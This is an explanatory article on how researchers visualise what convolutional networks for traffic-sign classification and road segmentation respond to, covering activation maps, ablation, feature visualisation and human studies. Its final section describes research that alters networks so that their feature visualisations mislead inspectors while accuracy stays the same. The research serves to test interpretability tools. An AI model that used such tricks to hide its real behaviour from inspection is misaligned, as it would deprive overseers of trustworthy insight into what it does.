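# Visualising what convolutional networks respond to when they classify and segment images

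## How convolutional networks classify and segment images

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through layers of small filters to produce an output, such as the name of an object. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in the filters using labelled example images until the outputs mostly match the labels. Image classification assigns one label to a whole image, while semantic segmentation assigns a label to each pixel. A trained network can contain millions of numbers with no description of what each one does, so researchers have developed visualisation methods that show which parts of an image, and which parts of the network, drive a given output. Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2023.

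Suppose a car's camera records a street with a speed limit sign and a parked van. A classifier receives a crop of the sign and outputs "speed limit 50". A segmentation network receives the whole frame and labels the asphalt as road, except for a dark patch next to the van, which it labels as car. Explaining the classifier's output means explaining a single score, but explaining the mislabelled patch involves perhaps a thousand pixels, each with its own scores, and somebody has to outline those pixels before any method can start.

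Transformers, a newer design that can combine information from distant parts of an image within one layer, now dominate benchmarks, though *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) notes that the computation they require limits real-time use. Convolutional networks remain common in a car's basic perception tasks. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark suite for in-vehicle computing, includes two of them (SSD for object detection and DeepLabv3+ for segmentation) and uses transformers for 3D perception and end-to-end driving.

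### Filters, channels and receptive fields

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of numbers, called weights, that slides across those grids. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. For example, a 3 × 3 filter for a grey image might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, with a constant of 0. The sum is 3 over an edge from black (0) on the left to white (1) on the right, 0 over a patch of even grey, and −3 over an edge from white to black.

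These sums form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, and each number in it is an activation. Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. After ReLU, the example filter still gives 3 for the dark-to-light edge but 0 for the light-to-dark one. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces one channel. A filter in the next layer typically takes all of these channels as input, so it could combine a red area with a curved edge. Researchers have to investigate whether any particular channel does something so easy to describe.

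Between convolutions, many networks shrink the grids by max pooling, which usually keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block. Pooling moves two positions at a time (this step length is the stride), which halves the grid's width and height. Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla (2015), who introduced SegNet, a segmentation network for road scenes, explain that pooling makes the output less dependent on small shifts of the image and makes each later activation depend on a larger area of the image, but discards the detail that marks the boundaries of objects.

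The part of the input image that can affect an activation is its receptive field. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, give a rule for how it grows. If the activations of one layer have receptive fields r pixels wide, and neighbouring activations lie s pixels apart in the image, then a filter k wide in the next layer has a receptive field of

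r + (k − 1) × s

pixels. Each pooling step with stride 2 doubles s, which is why receptive fields widen quickly in deep layers. The receptive field is only an outer limit, though. Pixels outside it cannot affect the activation at all, while pixels inside it may matter a great deal or hardly at all.

### From a traffic sign to a label

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a network small enough to follow from end to end. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA entered a committee of such networks in a 2011 competition on German traffic signs. The input is an image of a sign, cropped to exclude its surroundings and scaled to 48 × 48 pixels. The last column of the table comes from applying the rule above to the filter sizes.

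| Step | Channels | Grid | Receptive field of one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (red, green, blue) | 3 | 48 × 48 | 1 × 1 |
| Convolution, 7 × 7 | 100 | 42 × 42 | 7 × 7 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 100 | 21 × 21 | 8 × 8 |
| Convolution, 4 × 4 | 150 | 18 × 18 | 14 × 14 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 150 | 9 × 9 | 16 × 16 |
| Convolution, 4 × 4 | 250 | 6 × 6 | 28 × 28 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 250 | 3 × 3 | 32 × 32 |
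| Fully connected | 300 | 1 × 1 | 48 × 48 |
| Fully connected | 43 | 1 × 1 | 48 × 48 |

After the last pooling step, the image has become 250 channels of nine activations each. The next layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its 300 outputs is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before, so these outputs no longer correspond to places in the image. The final layer produces 43 raw scores, called logits, one for each class of sign.

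A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. Writing a_k for the logit of class k, it computes

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. With just three classes and logits of 5 for "speed limit 50", 3 for "speed limit 80" and 0 for "stop", the probabilities come to about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. If the logit for "speed limit 80" drops to 1, the probability of "speed limit 50" climbs to 98%, although its own logit has not moved. An explanation of a probability can therefore differ from an explanation of a logit. Whoever draws a heatmap, a picture over the input image in which brighter places supposedly matter more, has to choose one number for it to explain, the target score.

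For each labelled example, training computes a loss from the network's probabilities. The loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Training then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The IDSIA committee labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant. Stallkamp and colleagues found that more than 15% of the committee's errors were on photographs of a single physical right-of-way sign, a yellow diamond. These photographs were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. The networks may have relied on that yellow centre, but the errors alone cannot confirm this, because overexposure also alters the rest of the sign. The errors are even less useful for explaining how the committee labelled thousands of other images correctly.

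### From a street to a label for every pixel

Shelhamer and colleagues turned classifiers into segmentation networks by treating the fully connected layer as a convolution whose filter is as large as the grid beneath it. The converted network accepts images of any size, and when a larger image produces a larger grid, the filter slides across it. AlexNet, which classifies 227 × 227 pixel images, then produces a 10 × 10 grid of class scores from a 500 × 500 image. Each cell holds the scores for one large patch. A hundred cells are too few to trace a pedestrian's outline, so the network needs further layers to upsample (enlarge) the grid.

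An encoder-decoder network has about as many layers that enlarge the grid as layers that shrink it. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed the best-known layout of this kind, *U-Net*, for microscope images, but a crop of the street, 572 pixels on each side, illustrates it equally well. The encoder applies two 3 × 3 convolutions, each followed by ReLU, and then max pooling, four times in all. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles at every level, to 1,024, while the grid shrinks to 32 × 32 at the bottleneck, the layer of lowest resolution. After two more convolutions, each activation there has a receptive field of 140 × 140 pixels, enough to cover a wheel, the road under it and part of the car above.

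At each of its four levels, the decoder doubles the width and height of the grid, halves the number of channels, and joins on a copy of the encoder's channels from the matching level. Two more convolutions then combine the two sets. The path that carries each copy past the bottleneck is called a skip connection. At the end, a 1 × 1 convolution converts the 64 activations at each pixel into one logit per class. The output measures 388 × 388 because U-Net labels only pixels whose full surroundings lie inside the input. To label an image up to its edges, Ronneberger and colleagues extend it with a mirrored border.

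Skip connections exist because the bottleneck alone doesn't locate the edges of objects well. Badrinarayanan and colleagues compared small road-scene networks with and without the encoder's channels added back in the decoder. Without them, a score for how closely the predicted outlines match the true ones fell from 38.1 to 32.0. A picture of the bottleneck therefore only partly explains a segmentation, because it leaves out the information carried by the skip connections.

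The output itself has also changed. With the eleven classes that researchers often use for road scenes, the 388 × 388 pixels carry about 1.66 million logits, where the sign classifier had 43. "Why car?" has no answer until somebody says which pixels the question is about. That set of output pixels is the target region, M, and a common choice of target score adds up the logits for one class over it:

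S = Σ_(i,j)∈M a_car(i, j)

where a_car(i, j) is the logit for car at the pixel in row i and column j. In the street scene, M could be a single pixel in the mislabelled patch or the patch as a whole. It could also be every pixel that the network labelled as car, but then the real parked cars would supply most of the sum and the heatmap would say little about the mistake. The heatmap itself still covers the whole input, and its bright places may well fall outside M. The van next to the patch, for instance, belongs to the context, the part of the image outside the thing being labelled.

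### Road-scene data and the score for segmentation

Researchers in this field often use four collections of road images. The oldest, CamVid, was filmed from a car driving around Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge's *Motion-based Segmentation and Recognition Dataset* page, it has over ten minutes of video and 701 frames in which people labelled the pixels by hand, using 32 classes. Many experiments use a reduced version. Badrinarayanan and colleagues, for example, trained on 367 images and tested on 233, with eleven classes such as road, building, car and pole.

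Cityscapes is much larger. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes street scenes collected in 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators labelled 5,000 images in fine detail, taking more than an hour and a half per image, and another 20,000 coarsely. Of the 30 classes, 19 count towards the score. All the finely labelled images from a given city are in the same set (training, validation or test), so a network cannot do well by memorising particular streets. The team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, so results on Cityscapes are little guide to how a network performs in either.

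Two German traffic sign datasets have confusingly similar names. The recognition benchmark, from the 2011 competition, has 51,840 images in 43 classes, each showing one sign with a narrow margin around it. A heatmap for such an image can hardly show any influence of the wider street, which is cropped out. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013) contains 900 full road images with up to six signs in each, and the task includes finding them.

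The standard measure of segmentation quality is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class it is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly gave that class, FP those that it wrongly gave it, and FN those that it missed. Suppose cars cover 1,000 pixels and the network labels 900 pixels as car, 800 of them rightly. Then TP is 800, FP is 100 and FN is 200, and the IoU is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. The mean over all classes, mIoU, is the figure that papers usually report.

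Cordts and colleagues tested a predictor that ignores the image and gives each position in the frame its most frequent training label. It reached roughly 10% mIoU, which is a useful baseline. They also warn that IoU favours objects that fill a large area, so a nearby lorry can outweigh many distant pedestrians. IoU is also not very sensitive to outlines. In the comparison by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, removing the encoder's channels lowered the boundary score by 6.2 points but mIoU by only 3.2. A high IoU also doesn't show what the network used to recognise each class. For example, a network that recognises road partly by the cars on it could score very well on streets full of cars.

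### What a picture of the network can show

A bright area means different things in different visualisations. A map of one channel's activations shows where in the street scene that channel responds, perhaps along every kerb, but not whether the response affected the label "car". An image chosen or generated to maximise the channel's activation shows what the channel responds to most, and need not resemble this street. Other visualisations are computed from the target score. Some show which pixels the score is sensitive to and others show which pixels supply evidence for the class, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the score for car were S = 2a + 5b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, and in this frame a is 10 and b is 0. Changing b moves the score two and a half times as much as changing a by the same amount, but the whole of the present score, 20, comes from a. A correct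 sensitivity map would therefore be brighter at b than at a, while a correct map of evidence would highlight only a.

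## Activation maps: where each channel and layer responds

The simplest way to look inside a convolutional network is to draw one channel's activations as an image, called an activation map. A researcher runs a photograph through the trained network and turns each number in the channel's grid of activations into a shade of grey, with brighter shades for larger activations. This requires no target score, so the channel's map is the same whether the researcher is studying the label "car" or the label "road".

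### From a grid of numbers to a picture

A channel's grid is usually smaller than the photograph, so software enlarges it before overlaying it. This can make the map look more precise than it is. In the U-Net from the street example, neighbouring activations at the bottleneck lie 16 pixels apart, but each has a receptive field 140 pixels wide. A bright spot over a wheel could therefore be a response to a kerb 60 pixels away.

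If every channel has its own brightness scale, a channel that peaks at 0.1 looks as bright as one that peaks at 50. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), which describes a tool for browsing activations, uses one scale for a whole layer, from the smallest to the largest activation across all channels and images.

Even on a common scale, brightness doesn't measure importance. Doubling all the weights of one filter, along with its bias, doubles every activation in its channel after ReLU. If the weights that the next layer applies to that channel are then halved, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, even though the map is twice as bright.

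A layer with hundreds of channels also produces hundreds of maps, too many to compare by eye. One remedy is to combine them position by position. Writing A_k(i, j) for the activation of channel k in row i and column j, and K for the number of channels, the two usual combinations are

average(i, j) = (1/K) Σ_k A_k(i, j)

maximum(i, j) = max_k A_k(i, j)

Averaging over channels and taking the maximum can give opposite pictures. In a layer of 64 channels, for example, only one channel might respond to the kerb, with an activation of 8, while all 64 respond to the asphalt with an activation of 1. The asphalt is then brighter in the average (1 against 0.125), but the kerb is brighter in the maximum (8 against 1). Neither picture shows which channel responded or, therefore, what pattern it responded to.

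The other remedy is to reduce each channel to a single number, discarding its location information instead. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tried four such summaries, including a channel's average absolute activation and its largest activation. These summaries can be used to rank the channels in a layer or to check whether a channel responds more to one class of image than to another.

### Early, middle and late layers

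*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) describes a typical progression in a network that classifies retinal scans. The study shows the activation maps of 16 channels from each of eight convolutional layers. In the first two layers, the maps mostly trace edges and the boundaries between layers of the retina. Textures, contours and oval shapes are prominent in the third and fourth layers. The responses in the fifth and sixth layers cover smaller areas. In the last two layers, most of each map is dark, with a few bright spots.

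Photographs of everyday objects give similar results. In examples from Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues, an early layer has channels that respond to grass, fur and edges, while a later one has channels that respond to a dog's head or body. Larger receptive fields in later layers explain part of this change, because a filter with a receptive field seven pixels wide cannot respond to a whole head.

People write these descriptions by looking at a sample of maps and naming what they see. A channel that is bright on a dog's head in five photographs may also respond to teddy bears, which none of the five contained. Some late channels don't fit the progression. In the last convolutional block of InceptionV3, an image classifier, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found one channel that always responded in the bottom left corner and another that responded along the border, whatever the image showed.

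### Activation maps in driving networks

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) used the maximum over channels to examine networks that estimate the quantities a car needs for driving. The first network takes a frame from TORCS, a racing game, and outputs 13 numbers, such as the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and to the cars ahead. They trained it on 484,815 frames from 12 hours of play. They trained another network on photographs from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in European towns, to estimate the positions of the nearest cars between 2 and 25 metres ahead.

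Chen and colleagues drew response maps for the fourth of the five convolutional layers, showing the highest filter response at each pixel. The KITTI network's maps were bright over nearby cars, and the TORCS network's maps were very bright over lane markings. They concluded that the KITTI network had learned to respond to the cars when estimating distances.

This conclusion is plausible, but the maps only partly support it. The difference between the two networks may come from the images as well as the training, since most KITTI images contain no lane markings. Cars also have strong edges and high contrast, which many filters would respond to even in a network trained for another purpose. Comparing these maps with those of an untrained network, or of one trained to recognise buildings, would have helped to separate these explanations.

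In *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020) trained three small networks to copy a person's steering in a simulator. The first learned to follow a smooth race track, the second to keep its lane on a winding mountain road with many shadows, and the third to avoid traffic cones on the race track. Each has the same design, with three convolutional layers and 14,065 trainable parameters. For each network, the team picked a random training image and plotted the activations of every convolutional layer.

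The race-track network responded mainly to the edges of the road and moderately to lane markings. The mountain-road network responded clearly to solid lane markings and weakly to dashed ones. The third network responded very strongly to the cones and only mildly to lane markings. Samak and colleagues took this as confirmation that the networks had learned from steering angles alone to detect important features of the scene. They also found that high activations generally marked areas where the car could not drive, or the boundaries of those areas.

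However, each network received a different image, and only the third network's scenario contained cones. Feeding the same picture of a cone to all three would have shown whether the other two also respond to cones. The deepest maps are also coarse. The three layers use filters 11, 5 and 3 pixels wide and move them 5, 2 and 2 positions at a time, so an activation in the third layer can depend on an area 51 pixels wide in a 64 × 64 image. Neighbouring activations are 20 pixels apart, so the map is at most four cells across.

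The third network's driving is better evidence that it used the cones. Samak and colleagues changed the number and positions of the cones after training, and the car still drove with almost no interventions. A network that did not use the cones could hardly have steered around them in new places.

### Detecting a pattern and using it

The main objection to activation maps is that a strong activation shows that a channel detected a pattern, but not that the output depended on it. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection for networks that locate objects. One of its examples is a photograph of a horse and rider jumping a hurdle. The channels with the highest activations may be responding to the rider, or to something irrelevant to any label, so they may not explain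 why the network found a horse. The problem is worse for street scenes than for cropped traffic signs, because a street contains many classes and the channels for all of them are active at once.

Activation strength is also an imperfect basis for selecting images to represent a channel. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that how strongly an image activates a channel does not always correspond to how useful that activation is to the network's prediction.

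Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, offers a more careful way to name a channel. It measures how well the brightest parts of the channel's map overlap with areas that people have labelled as, say, wheels. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two areas, so it is more objective than a glance at a few maps. But *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a good overlap doesn't show whether removing the channel would affect what the network does with wheels.

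### Switching channels off

Ablation directly tests how channels affect a network's output. It sets some of a layer's channels to zero, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the new output with the original.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues did this with a version of SegNet that has four encoder layers of 64 channels each, trained on CamVid's road scenes. First, they summarised how strongly each channel responded to each training image by its root mean square,

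strength_k = √( (1/P) Σ_(i,j) A_k(i, j)² )

where P is the number of positions in the grid. They then recorded the N strongest channels for every training image, kept the channels in this collection, set all the others to zero and let the decoder produce a segmentation. Different images have different strongest channels, so N = 1 leaves more than one channel in place. In the fourth layer it leaves about 15% of them, or roughly ten.

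With N = 1 in the fourth layer, the network still labelled most of the static scene, such as road and buildings, correctly. However, it labelled cars as sidewalk and trees as buildings, and bollards grew into poles. Cars reappeared only when the team kept more channels. In shallower layers, the labelling was worse for the same N, and good results required an N of about 5 or 10, which kept at least half of the channels.

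Badrinarayanan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned where classes usually occur, since sidewalk is a reasonable guess for where a parked car was. They also suggest that deep channels are tuned to groups of related classes. The experiment supports only the claim that the retained channels were enough to segment the static classes, while segmenting cars required some of the others.

This result is probably due in part to choosing channels by root mean square, which favours those that respond over large areas. For example, a channel with an activation of 2 over half the frame has a strength of 1.41, while one with an activation of 6 over 2% of the frame has a strength of 0.85. Road, sky and building pixels in CamVid are about 40 to 50 times as common as those of cars, pedestrians and other small classes. Channels for cars would therefore tend to rank low even if they responded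 very strongly to every car.

Ablation also gives the decoder a kind of input that never occurred in training. The decoder learned to use all 64 channels, so its output when 54 of them are zero may reveal little about how it normally combines them. When Badrinarayanan and colleagues kept one channel at a time and set the other 63 to zero, they could not clearly interpret the results.

In later experiments, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues ranked InceptionV3's channels by how differently they responded to different classes. They could remove the bottom 74% without lowering the network's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Any of these channels could still have a bright activation map, even though the network classified equally well without them. The full network may still have used some of them, with the remaining channels carrying the same information.

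Dreyer and colleagues used ablation to compare ways of ranking channels for a single object in an image. They set the top-ranked channels to zero one after another and measured how much the logits over the object changed. A good ranking should make the logits fall quickly. Their networks included a U-Net trained on Cityscapes. They report that ranking channels by activation worked less well than ranking them by relevance, which measures how much each channel contributes to the target score, and that the difference was largest in images with several objects.

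### Reading the weights of the last layer

In the last layer of a segmentation network, nobody has to remove a channel to find its effect. U-Net ends with a 1 × 1 convolution, so the logit for class c at one pixel is

a_c(i, j) = b_c + Σ_k w_ck × A_k(i, j)

where w_ck is the weight that connects channel k to class c, and b_c is a constant. Each product w_ck × A_k(i, j) is exactly what the channel adds to the logit or takes away from it. A very bright channel with a weight of zero contributes nothing.

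*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) uses these weights to study what a hyperspectral camera adds to road segmentation. Such a camera divides light into many narrow wavelength bands, which different materials reflect in different proportions. The dataset, HSI-Drive, has 25 bands of red and near-infrared light. The paper uses weights and activations after showing that common kinds of class activation map for segmentation do not add up to the logits they are supposed to explain.

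They trained three U-Nets of the same design on 1, 3 and 25 bands. For the 25-band network only, they divided the 25 values at each pixel by their sum. This per-pixel normalisation removes differences in overall brightness. With three bands, for example, a sunlit pixel of (2, 4, 6) and a shaded pixel of (1, 2, 3) both become (0.17, 0.33, 0.5). The normalisation should make shaded and sunlit vegetation look alike, but it makes a white line harder to tell from grey asphalt. The 1-band and 3-band networks generally did better without it. The table gives each network's IoU on the test images, in per cent.

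| Input | Road | Road markings | Vegetation | Sky | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 band | 97.75 | 91.04 | 89.34 | 91.94 | 70.29 |
| 3 bands | 98.48 | 93.24 | 91.90 | 92.86 | 77.23 |
| 25 bands, normalised | 98.11 | 89.27 | 94.12 | 92.00 | 80.94 |

The 25-band network was best on vegetation and on "other", a mixed class that includes sidewalks, but worst on road markings. To investigate why, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared the 32 channels that enter the last layer of each network. Channel numbers are arbitrary, so channel 21 in one network has no particular connection to channel 21 in another, but channels can be matched by their weights. Each channel has five weights, one per class, and two channels with strongly correlated weights push the output towards the same classes.

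One set of matched channels had weights of about 0.2 for the vegetation, sky and "other" classes, and about −0.15 for road and road markings. At a pixel where such a channel has an activation of 10, it raises the first three logits by about 2 and lowers the other two by about 1.5. Its activation map therefore shows where the channel provides evidence against road and road markings.

The matched maps agree with the table in several ways:

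- **Vegetation and shadow:** The 25-band network responded more evenly to vegetation that was partly in sun and partly in shade. In the 1-band network, and to a lesser extent in the 3-band one, a channel that supports the label "road" also responded to some of the vegetation.
- **Road markings:** The channel for markings had blurrier edges in the 25-band network than in the other two. On the other hand, it didn't respond to anything outside the pavement, whereas the corresponding channels of the other networks did. The 25-band network also had fewer channels with a weight above 0.1 for markings.
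- **Sidewalk:** The 1-band and 3-band networks mislabelled a sidewalk as vegetation. Even the channels with the strongest responses for "other" gave no sign of having identified it correctly.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute the blurred markings to the normalisation. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the 25-band network differs from the others in both its number of bands and its normalisation, and the maps come from a few selected images. If they are right, a 25-band network without normalisation should do better on markings.

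Later results from the same group support this. In *Challenges in Hyperspectral Imaging for Autonomous Driving*, Basterretxea, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and Echanobe (2026) trained an improved U-Net on a newer version of the dataset, in which they corrected each image for the estimated strength of the light. With this correction, dropping the per-pixel normalisation raised the IoU for road markings from 87.27% to 89.97%, while vegetation hardly changed and sky fell by about two points. The activation maps had helped to identify a fault in the data preparation, but retraining was needed to test it.

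### Why the weights are readable only next to the output

Further from the output, a weight no longer gives a channel's effect on a class. Suppose a later layer combines two channels as h = ReLU(A_1 − A_2), and the logit for car is 2h. If A_1 is 3 and A_2 is 1, h is 2 and the logit is 4. If A_2 rises to 5, h and the logit are both 0, even though A_1 is as bright as before and the weights are the same. The first channel's effect depends on the second, so it differs between images and between places within an image. Max pooling also makes an activation's effect depend on others, because only the largest activation in each block gets through.

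Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also examined the output of a layer near the start of each network, which a skip connection carries to the final block. The layers after it use 3 × 3 filters, so each channel has nine weights for every filter that receives it. None of these weights belongs to a class, so the team had to match channels by the similarity of their activations. The 25-band network's maps were noisier around zebra crossings and curved lines, which fits its lower score on road markings, but no weight links those noisy activations to a particular logit.

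Ablation works at any depth, so it can test an early channel that the weights cannot explain. Reading the last layer leaves the network undisturbed but explains only the final step. For the dark patch that the network mislabelled as car, this reading would identify the channels that raised the car logit at those pixels. Their maps would probably be bright over the patch, much like the mistaken segmentation. They wouldn't show whether the channels were responding to the patch's darkness or to the van next to it, since both can lie within the receptive field of the same activation.

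## Images that a channel responds to most

An activation map shows where a channel responds in one photograph, but several things at that place could have caused the response. Comparing many images helps to narrow down the cause. If a channel responds strongly to wheels in all kinds of photographs, and weakly to shadows and other dark areas, wheels are the more likely cause. A channel's preferred image is the one that gives it the highest activation, usually averaged over all positions in the channel. Researchers look for this image in a collection of photographs or synthesise it.

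### Searching and synthesising

A program runs every photograph in a dataset through the network and keeps the few, often nine, with the highest average activation in the channel. Averaging favours photographs in which the pattern the channel responds to fills the frame. For small objects such as traffic signs, ranking photographs by their single highest activation and cropping each one to that activation's receptive field can work better.

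Synthesis goes by the names activation maximisation and feature visualisation. It looks for the image x that maximises

(1/P) Σ_(i,j) A_k(i, j) − λ R(x)

The first term is the average activation of channel k over its P positions. R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that is large for images unlike photographs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) describes the usual procedure, called gradient ascent:

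1. Start with random noise or a photograph.
2. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the quantity to be maximised.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this quantity, then return to step 2.

Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed throughout.

The earlier edge filter, with weights of −1, 0 and +1 from left to right, is a simple example. Before ReLU, the gradient for each pixel is the weight applied to it, so every step darkens the left column and brightens the right one. The procedure ends with black on the left, white on the right and an activation of 3. The middle column doesn't affect the activation, so without a regulariser it keeps its initial noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the result can depend heavily on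 the starting image.

The same procedure can synthesise an image for a class. *Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends maximising the class's logit rather than its softmax probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the logits of the other classes.

### Why the results need a regulariser

Without a regulariser, the procedure usually produces fine, high-contrast patterns that look like noise. They activate the channel strongly but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates them to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that change a network's answer. Pooling and strided convolutions seem to be part of the cause, because they make the gradient larger at some pixels than at their neighbours. Max pooling, for example, passes the gradient back to only one activation in each block. Over repeated steps, these differences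 build up into a fine pattern in the image, though according to the article, nobody fully understands the effect.

One common regulariser, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ_(i,j) ( |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| )

In a 10 × 10 image, a checkerboard of black and white pixels has a penalty of 180, while a single edge between a black half and a white half has a penalty of 10. The penalty therefore discourages noise far more than edges, though it discourages both. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which suppresses patterns that activate the channel only at one exact alignment. A third is to generate the image with a second network trained on photographs. This gives the most lifelike results, but a wheel in the picture may come from the generator rather than from what the channel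 responds to.

*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that regularisation is already an interpretation, added so that people can read the image. Photographs need no regularisation, but they contain much that is irrelevant to the channel. If the nine photographs that activate a channel most all show cars on asphalt, the channel might be responding to the cars or to the asphalt. Supporters of synthesis claim that it separates the cause of the response from things that merely appear alongside it.

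A single synthesised image can easily mislead, as an example from *Feature Visualization* shows. One channel's image contained eyes and downward curves, so the channel seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure produced several images and also rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

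### Naming a channel from labelled images

People still have to put these pictures into words. The overlap score that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017) automates this step, using a dataset in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. For each channel, the method finds the activation that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceed. It enlarges the channel's maps to the size of the labels and keeps the areas above this threshold. If B_k(x) is the bright area of channel k in image x, and L_c(x) is the area marked as concept c, the score is

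IoU_kc = Σ_x |B_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |B_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the vertical bars count pixels. Suppose two images contain wheels. In the first, the bright area covers 300 pixels and the wheels cover 500, with 200 in common, so the union is 600. In the second, the figures are 100, 300 and 50, and the union is 350. The score is (200 + 50) / (600 + 350), or about 0.26.

The channel is named after its highest-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If the bright areas and the wheels each covered 1,000 pixels in total, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough, so more than nine-tenths of a "wheel detector's" bright area could lie outside the wheels. Large concepts, however, can hardly ever reach the threshold. In a dataset of street scenes where road covers 30% of the pixels, a bright area of 0.5% gives an IoU of at most about 0.017, even if all of it is on the road, so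 networks for road scenes would need a different threshold.

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic names with human raters, using AlexNet trained to recognise places. Among channels that people had been able to describe, the raters accepted 37% of the automatic names in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the descriptions written by people. The method labelled one channel in the fourth layer "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Only the second name would lead a reader to expect the channel to respond to a flight of steps.

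They also tested whether individual channels are the right things to name. When they replaced the 256 channels of the fifth layer with random mixtures that preserved all the information, the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. Individual channels therefore match human concepts much more often than random mixtures of them do.

### Whether people can predict a channel's response

If the images a channel responds to most show what it has learned, people who study them should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated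 it strongly.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images and 92% after seeing photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people. When shown nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they chose correctly 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference.

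Photographs may have an advantage here because the questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how networks treat natural images. This seems right for driving networks, whose input comes from a camera.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested the claim that synthesised images isolate what causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a channel, and covered a different part of each copy with a 90 × 90 pixel square. The 323 crowd workers had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more, and each saw one kind of reference image or none. Accuracy was about 67% with synthesised images, 66–67% with other kinds of reference image, including plain photographs, and 60% with none. Choosing the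 copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%.

The squares were a crude intervention because they often covered more or less than the relevant pattern. Even so, if synthesised images isolated causes better than photographs do, they should have been more useful in this task, but they were not.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the original test to nine networks and more than 1,900 people. Photographs again helped more than synthesised images, and newer, larger networks were no easier to predict than InceptionV1. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the questions slightly harder by using less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthesised images. Preferred images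 therefore help people predict mainly a channel's most extreme responses, but many of its responses to an ordinary street scene will be more moderate.

### Networks altered to give misleading images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that synthesised images no longer reflected what the networks did with photographs. In InceptionV1, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. One altered output still responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, but responds to doughnuts when the input is synthesised, so gradient ascent draws a doughnut. Altering every output of the last layer in this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

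Their other method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually push activations far higher than photographs do, so the team added a filter that acts only at those levels. For example, if photographs never push the added filter's response above 10, subtracting 10 and applying ReLU gives an output of zero for every photograph, but 30 for a synthesised image that pushes the response to 40. In one layer of ResNet-50, another classifier, this made the synthesised images of all 512 channels nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

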